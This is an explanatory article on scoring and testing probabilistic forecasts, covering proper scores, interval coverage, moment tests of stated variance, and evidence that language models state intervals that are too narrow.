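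The integral used to discourage people from using the CRPS, and Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017) wrote a software package that supplies ready-made formulas for many distributions. For a normal forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an outcome $z$ standard deviations from the mean, the score is

$$\sigma\Big[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\Big],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. Tom's outcome has $z=0.5$ and his CRPS is 6.6 euros.

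Pinball loss scores one stated quantile. If the model gives the outcome probability $\tau$ of falling below $q$, the loss is $\tau(y-q)$ when the outcome $y$ is above $q$ and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ when it is below. The price was 15.6 euros below Tom's p90 of 125.6 euros, so his loss is 0.1 × 15.6, or about 1.6. The score is proper because the true quantile has the lowest expected loss. For example, raising a stated p90 by one cent adds 0.1 cents to the loss if the price ends up below it and reduces the loss by 0.9 cents if the price ends up above it. The expected increase and reduction are equal when the price has a 90% chance of being below the stated p90. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles, so a tester who has only five quantiles can average their five losses as a rough substitute, without guessing the shape of the tails.

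The interval score applies to a central interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss the outcome with probability $\alpha$. It equals the interval's width plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Tom's p10 and p90 form an 80% interval that is 51.3 euros wide and contains the price, so his score is 51.3. The interval score is $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the pinball losses of the two endpoints, so it is proper and elicits those two quantiles.

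| Score when the price is 110 euros | Tom | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for a price above 105 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Log score | 4.04 | 4.53 |
| CRPS | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Pinball loss of the p90 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Interval score, p10 to p90 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| Absolute error of the mean | 10 | 10 |

Ines gets a slightly better interval score than Tom, even though the price fell outside her interval, because her interval is much narrower than his. But one outcome is weak evidence. If prices really follow Tom's distribution, the interval score will average about 70 for him and 116 for her over many harvests.

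The last row of the table is also a proper score. Lerch and colleagues note that squared error is proper when applied to the forecast's mean, and absolute error is proper when applied to its median. Neither is strictly proper, because distributions with the same mean get the same squared error, and those with the same median get the same absolute error. A benchmark can therefore use a proper score without testing the spread.

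Testers can also score a point forecast with the wrong error measure. *Prediction scores* observes that applied work often uses the absolute error with the mean. Rosa's forecast gave a 90% probability to 93.33 euros and a 10% probability to 160. If her distribution is exactly right, her median of 93.33 has an average absolute error of 6.7 euros, while her mean of 100 has an average absolute error of 12. A tester who scored her mean by absolute error would penalise her for correctly reporting a skewed distribution.

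### Why coverage can be gamed

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. It is easier to understand than any of these scores, but a forecaster can achieve perfect coverage without knowing anything about the outcomes.

Suppose a model gives ten 90% intervals for the wheat price, nine from 0 to 1,000 euros and one from 0 to 1 euro. Its coverage will be 90%, which is correct. If prices follow Tom's distribution, a 90% interval taken from that distribution has an expected interval score of about 83, while this model's average is about 1,100.

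Those intervals are obviously wrong, but a milder version could easily go unnoticed. A developer whose model's intervals cover too few outcomes could widen them on easy questions, where extra width looks harmless, and leave them too narrow on hard ones. Overall coverage would then be right even though almost every interval was too wide or too narrow. Coverage is still worth reporting alongside a proper score because it shows whether the intervals are too narrow on average.

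### What a halved spread costs

The log score and the CRPS both elicit the whole distribution, but they differ greatly in how much they penalise a given fault. Suppose the outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a model states the right mean and a standard deviation of $s$. Its expected CRPS is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1+s^2)}{\pi}}-\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi},$$

and its expected log score is

$$\ln s+\frac{1}{2s^2}+\tfrac12\ln 2\pi.$$

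| Expected value | States 0.5 | States 1 (correct) | States 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of the mean | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| CRPS | 0.610 | 0.564 | 0.656 |
| Log score | 2.23 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 90% interval score | 6.27 | 4.13 | 6.58 |
| Coverage of the 90% interval | 59% | 90% | 99.9% |

When outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, a forecast with the correct mean but half the correct standard deviation has a CRPS only 8% worse than the correct forecast, although its 90% intervals miss the outcome 41% of the time. Its log score is worse by 0.81 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), mostly because of outcomes far from the mean. For example, the correct forecast gives an outcome of 2 about 200 times as much density as the narrow one does. The absolute error of the mean is the same for both, so a benchmark of point forecasts would not detect the fault.

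The model that states 0.5 gets a better CRPS than the one that states 2, but a worse log score. The ranking of an overconfident model against an overcautious one can therefore depend on which score is used. Rankings can also change between yes/no questions and whole distributions, as Merrill, Lee and Karger found when they compared Brier scores with the CRPS.

The small change in the CRPS can be detected with few questions. If one forecaster states a standard deviation of 1 and another states 0.5 on the same independent questions, the gap between their average scores should reach two standard errors after about 32 questions with the CRPS and 28 with the log score. But real forecasters also differ in accuracy, and with the CRPS a slightly better mean can make up for a very bad variance. A well-calibrated forecaster whose errors are 8% larger has the same CRPS as the one who states 0.5. With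 the log score, the calibrated forecaster's errors would have to be 2.2 times as large.

This sensitivity makes the log score good at exposing overconfidence, but it also makes the score depend heavily on the tails the tester assumes. In the earlier wheat forecast, with a p90 of 145 euros, the tester could assume either flat tails that end at 165 or exponential tails that never end. If the price turns out to be 170, the log score is infinite with the flat tails and 6.5 with the exponential ones. The CRPS changes little, from 51.4 euros with the flat tails to 50.6 with the exponential ones. The model gave the same five quantiles in both cases, so the infinite score comes from the tester's assumption. When a model supplies only quantiles, pinball loss or the CRPS is probably the safer choice.

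Switching from euros to cents multiplies every CRPS by 100, so mixed units distort an average CRPS just as they distort raw errors. The same switch adds the same constant to every forecaster's log score, so the gaps between forecasters don't change. Switching to a logarithmic scale wouldn't change those gaps either.

### Scores weighted towards the tails

Some users care mainly about extreme outcomes. The bakery might only be in trouble if wheat costs more than 120 euros. Because the CRPS adds up Brier scores over thresholds, a tester can give some thresholds more weight than others:

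$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz.$$

For the bakery, $w(z)$ could be 1 above 120 euros and 0 below. The score remains proper because each threshold's Brier score is proper and the weights don't depend on the outcome. It is no longer strictly proper because it ignores how the forecaster spreads probability below 120 euros. The tester has to choose the weights in advance and score every harvest, including those with ordinary prices.

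Even with weighting, a bad tail can be hard to detect. If prices follow Tom's distribution, about 16% of them will exceed 120 euros, which Ines considers almost impossible. Yet her weighted score averages 1.67 euros, only 10% worse than Tom's 1.52, while her ordinary log score is worse by 6.1 nats. Lerch and colleagues draw on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test for choosing between two hypotheses, to suggest that the unweighted log score gives better tests of which forecast is superior.

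Weighted scores are already used to evaluate language models' forecasts, though not always to test tails. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates forecasts on Context-is-Key, a benchmark of 71 tasks in which a text adds information missing from the past numbers, such as a coming plant shutdown. The benchmark's version of the CRPS gives extra weight to a region of interest and penalizes forecasts that violate a constraint stated in the text.

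### The forecaster's dilemma

Waiting for extreme events and then checking who predicted them is simpler, but it rewards exaggeration. The public often judges forecasters this way. Lerch and colleagues mention the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and the Italian scientists who were convicted of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake and later acquitted on appeal.

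Lerch and colleagues showed this with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the outcome was the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. A perfect forecaster knew μ and stated the correct distribution. An unconditional forecaster always stated the overall distribution, a normal with mean 0 and variance 1. An "extremist" knew μ but added 2.5 to the mean. The table gives the mean absolute error of their point forecasts over all rounds and over the rounds with roughly the highest 5% of outcomes.

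| Forecaster | All outcomes | Outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores far worse than the perfect forecaster overall but better on extreme outcomes. Selecting cases by their outcome makes even an ideal forecast look biased, because an extreme outcome is usually due partly to noise that nobody could have predicted. When the outcome was 2, the perfect forecaster's mean averaged 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averaged 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

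Scoring whole distributions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bakery applies the log score only after harvests with a price above 120 euros. Tom can improve his score by claiming the price is certain to exceed 120. This raises his density at every price above 120 by a factor of about 6.3, so he gains 1.8 nats every time he is scored. He loses nothing when the price stays below 120, because the bakery doesn't score him. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same incentive in business, where an evaluation may begin only after something has gone wrong, such as a shop running out of strawberries by midday.

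Language models have no career incentives, but a tester can still create this bias by accident. If the tester looks only at the year's largest inflation surprises, the models' stated tails will look too thin even if the models were perfectly calibrated.

The remedy is to choose cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. A tester can take every question on which the model gave at least a 10% chance to inflation above 4%, and check how often inflation exceeded 4%. An ideal forecaster passes this check, because the selection uses only information available before the outcome. The tester can also keep all the questions and use a weighted score.

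### How Metaculus scores distributions

Metaculus, the forecasting platform, bases all its scores on the log score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. For a continuous question, it takes the natural logarithm of the stated density at the outcome. It scales density so that a flat forecast over the question's range has a height of 1. It also adds 0.01 to every density and limits how sharp a forecast can be by capping its height at about 35.

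The added 0.01 prevents infinite penalties, but it also means that once an outcome is far enough into the tail, the score no longer reflects how overconfident the forecast was. Suppose a wheat question has a range from 0 to 200 euros. Without the added 0.01, Ines's log score would be about −15 if the price were 130 euros and −47 if it were 150. With it, the score is about −4.6 in both cases.

If the outcome falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores only the total probability that the forecaster placed beyond the bound it crossed, as if it were a yes/no question. This is sensible because Metaculus doesn't collect densities outside the range. But if the range ends at 200 euros, two forecasters who put the same probability above 200 get the same score for a price above it, even if one expected a price just over 200 and the other expected 500.

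Metaculus converts the log score into more readable forms. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one and ranges from −230 to +183 on continuous questions. The Peer score is based on the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so the Peer scores on a question add to zero. This adjusts for difficulty, which helps when some questions are much more predictable than others.

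### Bots and professional forecasters

Metaculus uses these scores in FutureEval, a series of tournaments with live questions, in which bots built on language models compete against a team of ten professional forecasters. In the head-to-head score, zero means a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better. On a yes/no question, for example, the bots would score −1.25 if they gave the actual outcome a probability of 79% and the professionals gave it 80%.

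The professionals no longer have a clear lead over the bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, that the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, with a p-value of 0.935. The bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually in the summer tournament, down from nine of ten in the spring.

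*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) also breaks down the spring comparison between bots and professionals by question type. The bots scored −2.51 on yes/no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones, up from a numeric score of −23.2 in the second quarter of 2025. Only 27 of the 99 shared questions were numeric, and Wilson considered the sample too small for a confidence interval, so the result doesn't show that bots are now better than professionals at stating distributions. The improvement since 2025 is still large enough to note.

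Even a reliable lead would be weak evidence about the spread that any one model states. FutureEval combines a team's numeric forecasts by averaging their distributions. When the members disagree about the mean, the law of total variance makes the variance of the combined forecast larger than the average variance of the members' forecasts. A team of ten overconfident bots could therefore be well calibrated. Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that place almost no probability inside the question's range, and Wilson acknowledges that this spares the bots the penalty for their worst forecasts.

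Some bots raised their scores without forecasting any better. On questions about counts, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, their builders put all the probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers. Squeezing the probability for each whole number into a tenth of the space raises the density there tenfold and adds 2.3 nats to the score, provided the density stays under the sharpness limit. Metaculus calls these forecasts "porcupine distributions" and responds by converting such questions to a format with separate outcomes. The spikes would hardly affect the CRPS, which depends on cumulative probabilities.

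### Equal scores, different faults

An average score can rank forecasters, but it shows little about what is wrong with a distribution. In an extreme example from Cooke (2022), *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, an expert assigns heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses. Under any familiar proper score, the expert gets the same score for 100 heads as for 50, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the probability was wrong.

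Distributions over numbers have a similar problem. In this example, the outcome is again normal with a standard deviation of 1, and four forecasters all state normal distributions. Three have a fault, while the other only has less information. The last two columns describe their standardised errors (errors divided by the stated standard deviation).

| Forecaster | CRPS | Log score | Mean of standardised errors | Their standard deviation |
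|---|---|---|---|---|
| States half the correct standard deviation | 0.61 | 2.23 | 0 | 2 |
| States 1.66 times the correct standard deviation | 0.61 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.6 |
| States a mean that is 0.4 too low | 0.61 | 1.50 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Has less information and correctly states 1.08 | 0.61 | 1.50 | 0 | 1 |

All four forecasters have the same CRPS, and the CRPS ratios in *OpenEstimate* can't separate such cases either. Adding the log score helps detect errors in spread, but it doesn't distinguish the forecaster with the biased mean from the one with no error in mean or spread. The first should raise its forecasts, while the second needs to read more news. The mean and standard deviation of the standardised errors distinguish all four, which is why testers use moment tests alongside scores.

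## Testing whether stated variance matches forecast errors

Moment tests compare a summary of the stated distributions, such as their mean or variance, with what happened. The oldest uses only the mean, and economists have since built several that also use the variance.

### Regressing outcomes on stated means

Suppose many people each state a distribution for their future income. Person $i$'s distribution has a mean of $\mu_i$, and the income turns out to be $y_i$. The regression test fits the line

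$$y_i=a+b\mu_i+e_i.$$

Under rational expectations, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, because errors can't be related to anything people knew when they made the forecast, including the forecast itself. If the slope $b$ were 0.5, someone who expected 10,000 dollars more than a friend would end up only 5,000 dollars ahead on average, so the stated means were too far apart. Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed this method in 1969, and *Machine Spirits* (2026) applies it to language-model agents in an asset market. A stricter version checks whether the errors are related to other things the forecaster knew, such as current income.

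The stated variance appears nowhere in the regression, so Ines and Tom would get identical results.

### Adding the stated variance

Crossley and colleagues proposed two tests that use it. Their mean-variance test checks whether the errors $e_i=y_i-\mu_i$ average zero and whether the variance of the errors equals the average stated variance. The second condition follows from the law of total variance. If $I$ is what a person knows, then

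$$\mathrm{Var}(e)=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(e\mid I)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(E[e\mid I]\big).$$

Under rational expectations, the expected error is zero whatever the person knows, so the last term is zero. The remaining term is the average of the true variances, which equal the stated variances.

The variance test takes each person's stated variance $s_i^2$ and subtracts the squared gap between that person's forecast error and the average error. If the average of these differences is more than about two standard errors from zero, the test rejects rational expectations at the 5% level. Testing the mean and the variance separately shows which is wrong.

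Their aggregate-distribution test pools everyone's stated distributions. If people on average give a 12% chance to an income between 30,000 and 45,000 dollars, about 12% of them should end up in that range. The test compares all the ranges at once, with no assumption about the shape of anyone's distribution. The forecasts and the outcomes can come from different people, as long as both groups are random samples from the same population.

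This version requires the probability format. Averaging everyone's p10 doesn't give the p10 of the pooled distribution, so with percentiles the tester has to estimate each person's mean and variance and compare those of the pool with the outcomes:

$$\overline{s^2}+\mathrm{Var}(\mu)=\mathrm{Var}(y).$$

The left side is the average stated variance plus the variance of the stated means.

Crossley and colleagues proved that if a forecaster satisfies any two of the three tests (regression, mean-variance and the aggregate test on means and variances), the third must hold as well. The reason is that outcomes are stated means plus errors, so

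$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathrm{Var}(e)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mu,e).$$

The regression test requires the covariance to be zero, and the mean-variance test requires $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ to equal the average stated variance. Together these conditions imply the aggregate condition, and any other two of the three imply the remaining one.

The theorem also means that, in a large enough sample, no forecaster can fail exactly one of the tests. In the table below, the correct means have a variance of 100 across questions, and the outcomes have a variance of 100 around those means. All four forecasters are right on average.

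| Forecaster | Regression slope | Average stated variance / variance of errors | Variance of pooled forecasts / of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct distributions | 1 | 100 / 100 | 200 / 200 |
| States half the correct variance | 1 | 50 / 100 | 150 / 200 |
| Assigns the correct distributions to the wrong questions at random | 0 | 100 / 300 | 200 / 200 |
| Doubles each mean's distance from the average, and states a variance of 200 | 0.5 | 200 / 200 | 600 / 200 |

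Each of the three faulty forecasters passes one test and fails the other two, so running the regression and the mean-variance test together is enough to catch them all.

### A test for stated means alone

Many surveys ask only for an expected value. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2020), in *Rationalizing Rational Expectations*, worked out how much a tester can learn from such data when the forecasts and outcomes come from separate surveys. An outcome is a rational mean plus an unpredictable error, so outcomes must be more spread out than stated means. More precisely, the two must have the same average, and for every threshold $t$

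$$E[\max(t-y,0)]\ge E[\max(t-\mu,0)].$$

D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues proved that if the distribution of outcomes is a mean-preserving spread of the distribution of forecast means, some group of rational forecasters could have produced the data. Therefore, no other test that uses only these two distributions can detect more violations than a test of this condition.

In one example, the unpredictable part of the outcome has a variance of 1. Most people state the correct mean, but 10% are too optimistic by $a$ and 10% are too pessimistic by $a$. Comparing the average stated mean with the average outcome never reveals these errors, because they cancel out. Checking whether outcomes have a larger variance than the stated means reveals them only when $a$ is above 2.24, while the mean-preserving-spread test reveals them from 1.755.

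D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues applied their test to earnings forecasts from the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. The average forecast was not significantly biased, but the test rejected the hypothesis of rational expectations at the 1% level. It also rejected the hypothesis for people without a college degree, but not for graduates.

The test has two limits that matter for language models. It reduces to comparing averages on yes/no questions, and it ignores the stated variance, so halving every stated spread would not change the result.

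### The Berea students

Crossley and colleagues applied all these tests to the Berea Panel Study, which followed 720 students who entered a college in Kentucky in 2000 and 2001. While in college, the students estimated the minimum, quartiles and maximum of their future income. After graduating, they gave probabilities for ten ranges of family income, and the survey later recorded what they earned.

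The students were too optimistic and too certain. When they started college, they overestimated their income at 28 by $18,000 on average. Their average stated variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about $11,000, but their errors had a standard deviation of about $21,000. By the end of college, the bias had fallen to $5,900, the stated standard deviation to $8,500, and the standard deviation of the errors to $13,400. The mean and variance tests both rejected rational expectations in every college year.

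The graduates' forecasts are better for trying out the variance test because their means were much more accurate. Crossley and colleagues compared one-year-ahead forecasts with incomes in each year from 2007 to 2013, and five-year-ahead forecasts with incomes from 2011 to 2013. For the five-year-ahead forecasts of 2013 income, the regression had a slope of 0.87 and did not reject rational expectations (p = 0.30), but the variance test rejected it (p = 0.0002) because the graduates had greatly underestimated how uncertain their incomes were.

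| Test | Rejections at the 5% level, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Mean-preserving spread | 0 |
| Aggregate distribution, range by range | 5 |
| Regression on means | 7 |
| Joint test (mean-variance and aggregate) | 8 |
| Variance part of the mean-variance test alone | 9 |

The regression rejected in seven of the ten comparisons. The variance test on its own rejected in the other three, but the joint test rejected in only one of those. The joint test checks three conditions at once, which can make it less likely to detect a modest failure of one of them. Two of the variance test's three extra rejections are weak, with p-values of 0.046 and 0.030, and the ten comparisons mostly involve the same people.

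Some of the graduates' apparent overconfidence could also come from how Crossley and colleagues treated the survey's top income range, which runs from $135,000 to $1 million. They treated it as ending at $150,000, which may understate the variance in the forecasts of people who thought a very high income was possible.

### Testing one model on many questions

The Berea graduates all forecast the same quantity in the same units. A language model usually answers questions in many different units, so the tester should use standardised errors:

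$$z_i=\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{s_i}.$$

If the stated distribution is correct, the expected squared error is $s_i^2$, whatever the distribution's shape. The average of $z_i^2$ over many questions should therefore be close to 1. A higher average is a sign of overconfidence, and a lower one of too much caution.

Here is an example with five questions.

| Question | Stated mean | Stated standard deviation | Outcome | $z$ | $z^2$ |
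|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat price (euros per tonne) | 100 | 10 | 118 | 1.8 | 3.24 |
| Unemployment rate (%) | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| A firm's revenue (million dollars) | 50 | 4 | 44 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Tomorrow's highest temperature (°C) | 21 | 2 | 22 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Visitors to a museum (thousands) | 80 | 5 | 87 | 1.4 | 1.96 |

The average of $z^2$ is 1.59. If the errors are normal and independent, $z^2$ has a variance of 2, so the average over $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. With five questions the standard error is 0.63, so an average of 1.59 is unremarkable. With 200 questions it is 0.1, so the same average would be almost six standard errors above the expected value of 1. The square root of 1.59 is 1.26, which suggests that the stated standard deviations should be about 26% larger.

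A smaller fault takes more data to detect. If the stated standard deviations are 10% too small, the average of $z^2$ will be about 1.23, and it takes roughly 145 questions for the excess over 1 to reach two standard errors.

The formula $\sqrt{2/n}$ depends on the errors being normal. The general standard error is $\sqrt{(\kappa-1)/n}$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised error. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, so the standard error is twice as large for the t distribution. A safer method is to draw one simulated outcome from each of the model's stated distributions, calculate the average of $z^2$, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the average would vary around 1 if every stated distribution were correct.

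Two other problems can push the average of $z^2$ up. If the forecast means are biased, they add the square of the average standardised error, so an average $z$ of 0.5 adds 0.25 even when the stated variance is correct. Subtracting the squared average of $z$ removes this effect. A single tiny stated variance can also dominate the result. If a model states a standard deviation of 0.1 euros and misses by 2 euros, $z^2$ is 400, which adds 2 to the average over 200 questions. The tester should check such cases for mistakes in units and report the result with and without them.

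### Faults that cancel out

An average $z^2$ of 1 does not show that the individual variances are right. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the easy questions it states a variance of 200, but its errors have a variance of only 100. On the hard ones it states 400, but its errors have a variance of 600. The average of $z^2$ is 0.5 on the easy questions and 1.5 on the hard ones, so the overall average is 1. If the errors are normal, the 90% intervals contain 98% of the easy outcomes and 82% of the hard ones, so the overall coverage is also correct, at 90%.

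Regressing the squared errors on the stated variances reveals the fault:

$$(y_i-\mu_i)^2=a+b\,s_i^2+u_i.$$

If the stated variances are correct, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. In this example the slope is 2.5 and the intercept is −400, because the model does not widen its forecasts enough when a question is hard. A slope below 1 would mean that the stated variances differ too much between questions or contain random noise.

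Mixing quantities with different units can also distort this regression. Revenues have large errors and large stated variances while inflation rates have small ones, so combining them can produce a slope near 1 even if the model can't tell an uncertain revenue from a predictable one. Dividing the squared errors and stated variances by the past variance of each quantity removes most of this effect. Squared errors also vary much more on hard questions, so the tester should give those questions less weight or use standard errors that allow for the difference.

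If a model states the same variance every time, the regression cannot estimate a slope. The tester can instead check whether the squared standardised errors vary with something known in advance, such as the subject of the question or how many months ahead the forecast is.

### How overconfident language models are

Most evidence on language models comes from intervals instead of stated variances. The largest test of forecasts is QuantSightBench, the set of 1,000 news questions by Qin and Andriushchenko. A typical question asks for the annual silver supply deficit in 2025. The outcomes date from September 2025 to January 2026, and the models could search a fixed collection of earlier news articles.

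Two other benchmarks use questions about settled facts. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested 99% intervals on estimation puzzles, and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested eleven models' 95% intervals for population statistics such as disease prevalence.

Coverage provides a rough test of variance. If the errors are normal and a model's intervals are too narrow by the same factor on every question, the coverage determines that factor. The last column shows the result.

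| Source and model | Stated level | Actual coverage | Standard deviation of errors / stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro (best) | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.3% | 1.4 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, DeepSeek v3.2 (worst) | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 |
| Epstein and colleagues, average of models | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, best | 95% | 44% | 3.4 |
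| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, worst | 95% | 9% | 17 |

By this calculation, the mean squared standardised error would be about 1.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 for DeepSeek v3.2. These figures are approximate, because a few very large errors would raise the average of $z^2$ much more than they would reduce the coverage.

Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, and for all three the shortfall in coverage grew as the confidence level rose. If the intervals had been too narrow by a constant factor of 1.3 and the errors normal, the shortfall would have shrunk from about 12 percentage points at the 80% level to 8 at the 95% level. Either the models widened their intervals too little when asked for more confidence, or their errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution.

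Leaving the 90% confidence level out of the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's coverage from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Without that target, a model's range may not represent a 90% interval, so the drop is not evidence of worse judgement.

Coverage was lower for large answers. Most models covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10 but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000, where several covered less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. However, grouping questions by outcome exaggerates the problem somewhat, because unexpectedly large outcomes are more likely to fall in the top group. Grouping questions by the model's median forecast would avoid this.

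The number of searches the models made is a better sign that they misjudge difficulty, because they chose it before knowing the outcome. Across all the models, coverage was about 86% when they searched once and 65% when they searched five times. They seem to have recognised the harder questions, since they kept searching, but they didn't widen their intervals enough. Qin and Andriushchenko also found that every model gave wider intervals when its errors were larger. However, they divided both the width and the error by the outcome, which can make the two look related even if they aren't.

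Background text generally improved coverage, and the search tool mainly helped the weaker models. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%, but GPT-5.1's was 77.1% at low effort and 76.0% at high effort. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* likewise reports no consistent benefit from more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment, web search worsened the predictions of already accurate models.

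Newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors from the same company, and even newer ones have since come out, so the levels in the table are probably out of date. Overconfidence has not disappeared, though. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), a frontier model chose open conjectures in geometric analysis and stated its chance of resolving each one. Its probabilities averaged 62% on 87 problems, which implies about 54 successes, but it solved only nine. Because these are yes/no forecasts, the error is in the mean, and comparing the average probability with the success rate is enough to detect it.

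Testers can correct narrow intervals if they have enough questions with known answers. Conformal prediction, in its simplest form, widens all of a model's intervals by whatever amount would have produced the right coverage on those questions. Epstein and colleagues used a method of this kind, which raised coverage to 99% and reduced the interval score by 54%. But applying the same correction to every question can't fix a model that is too cautious on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

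### Noise in the stated means

A model can look overconfident because its stated mean varies at random from one answer to the next. Suppose its underlying distribution for the wheat price is correct and has a standard deviation of 10 euros, but each stated mean also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The errors then have a variance of 100 + 25 = 125, so the average of $z^2$ is 1.25 instead of 1. The same noise lowers the slope of the regression on means below 1. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues' test is robust to this noise if it is smaller than the unpredictable part of the outcome. The range-by-range aggregate test is also robust to it, because random errors in the stated probabilities average out.

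The simplest remedy is to ask the question several times and average the means. With five answers, the variance of the noise in this example falls to 5 and the average of $z^2$ falls to 1.05. *Blind Spots* (2026), which asks models how likely they are to complete computer tasks, averages five estimates per task.

Another method needs only two answers per question. If the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other, then

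$$E\big[(y-\mu_A)(y-\mu_B)\big]=s^2,$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two stated means and $s^2$ is the correct variance. The tester multiplies the two errors instead of squaring one of them, and the noise drops out on average. Neither method removes an error that a model makes every time it sees a particular wording, so the answers should come from several paraphrases.

Whether to remove the noise depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who asks a model once gets the noise along with the forecast, so the forecast they get is overconfident. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the QuantSightBench results. If the best model's underlying distributions were correct, its noise would need about 70% as much variance as those distributions to produce those results.

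### Common shocks

A shock that hits every outcome can also make a correct forecaster fail this test. Suppose a model forecasts inflation in 50 countries and states a variance of 4 for each, with 1 from global events and 3 from domestic ones. An oil shock then raises inflation everywhere by two percentage points, or two standard deviations of the global component. The squared errors average about 4 + 3, so the average of $z^2$ is about 1.75. If the tester treats the countries as independent, the standard error is 0.2 and the model looks badly overconfident, even though its stated variances were correct.

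Crossley and colleagues adapted the variance test to such cases. Subtracting the average error removes any shock that adds the same amount to every outcome, which leaves a variance of 3 to compare with the stated 4. Under rational expectations, the variance of the remaining errors can be smaller than the average stated variance but not larger, so the test is one-sided and rejects only when people seem overconfident. The average error is no longer informative because a shock could always explain it.

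This version is weaker because a model that ignored global events and stated a variance of 3 would pass, so the test can miss the kind of risk that matters in a crisis. Subtracting the average also doesn't help if a shock sharply raises inflation in some countries and sharply lowers it in others. Crossley and colleagues note that without any assumption about the form of the shock, a tester can never reject rational expectations using a single period. The better remedy is to collect forecasts for many dates and resample whole dates when calculating the standard errors. *Blind Spots* similarly resamples whole tasks, which keeps repeated attempts at one task together.

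When Crossley and colleagues allowed for common shocks, they also switched from income to its logarithm. The variance test still rejected rational expectations for every college year, but no longer for the graduates' forecasts of their income at 28 or 29. With five-year-ahead forecasts, for example, the p-value rose from below 0.0001 to 0.15. Allowing for shocks can't explain that change, because it makes the test one-sided, and a one-sided test rejects more easily when errors exceed the stated variance. The switch to logarithms must be responsible, perhaps because it reduces the influence of a few high incomes.

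Common shocks may explain some of the coverage shortfall in QuantSightBench, whose outcomes all fall within five months. But the best model's coverage is 11 percentage points too low, which would be statistically significant unless the 1,000 questions contained no more information than about 30 independent ones.

### Telling theories of belief apart

Economists also use stated variances to work out why forecasts go wrong. *How Do Agents Form Macroeconomic Expectations?* (Wang, 2024) compares several theories that have different implications for stated uncertainty. Suppose inflation, measured from its long-run average, equals 0.9 times its previous value plus a shock with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows this rule and the latest figure should state a variance of 1 for the next period, and the forecast errors will also have a variance of 1.

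Under sticky expectations, only some forecasters see the latest figure each period, and the rest rely on older ones. The people with old figures know less, so they state more uncertainty. If half of them update each period, the average stated variance is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.5\times0.9^2}\approx1.68.$$

The errors in the average forecast have a variance of only about 1.25, because the individual forecasters' errors partly cancel.

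Under diagnostic expectations, all forecasters see the latest figure but overreact to it. If they overshoot the rational forecast by half the gap between it and their own previous forecast, their errors also have a variance of about 1.25. Overreaction doesn't change the variance they state, which remains 1. The average forecasts are equally inaccurate under the two theories, but we can distinguish the theories by the stated variance.

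(Wang's own formulas put both error variances below 1. That can't be right in this setting, because no forecast can have a lower expected squared error than the rational forecast based on the latest figure. The figures of 1.25 come from working through the errors directly.)

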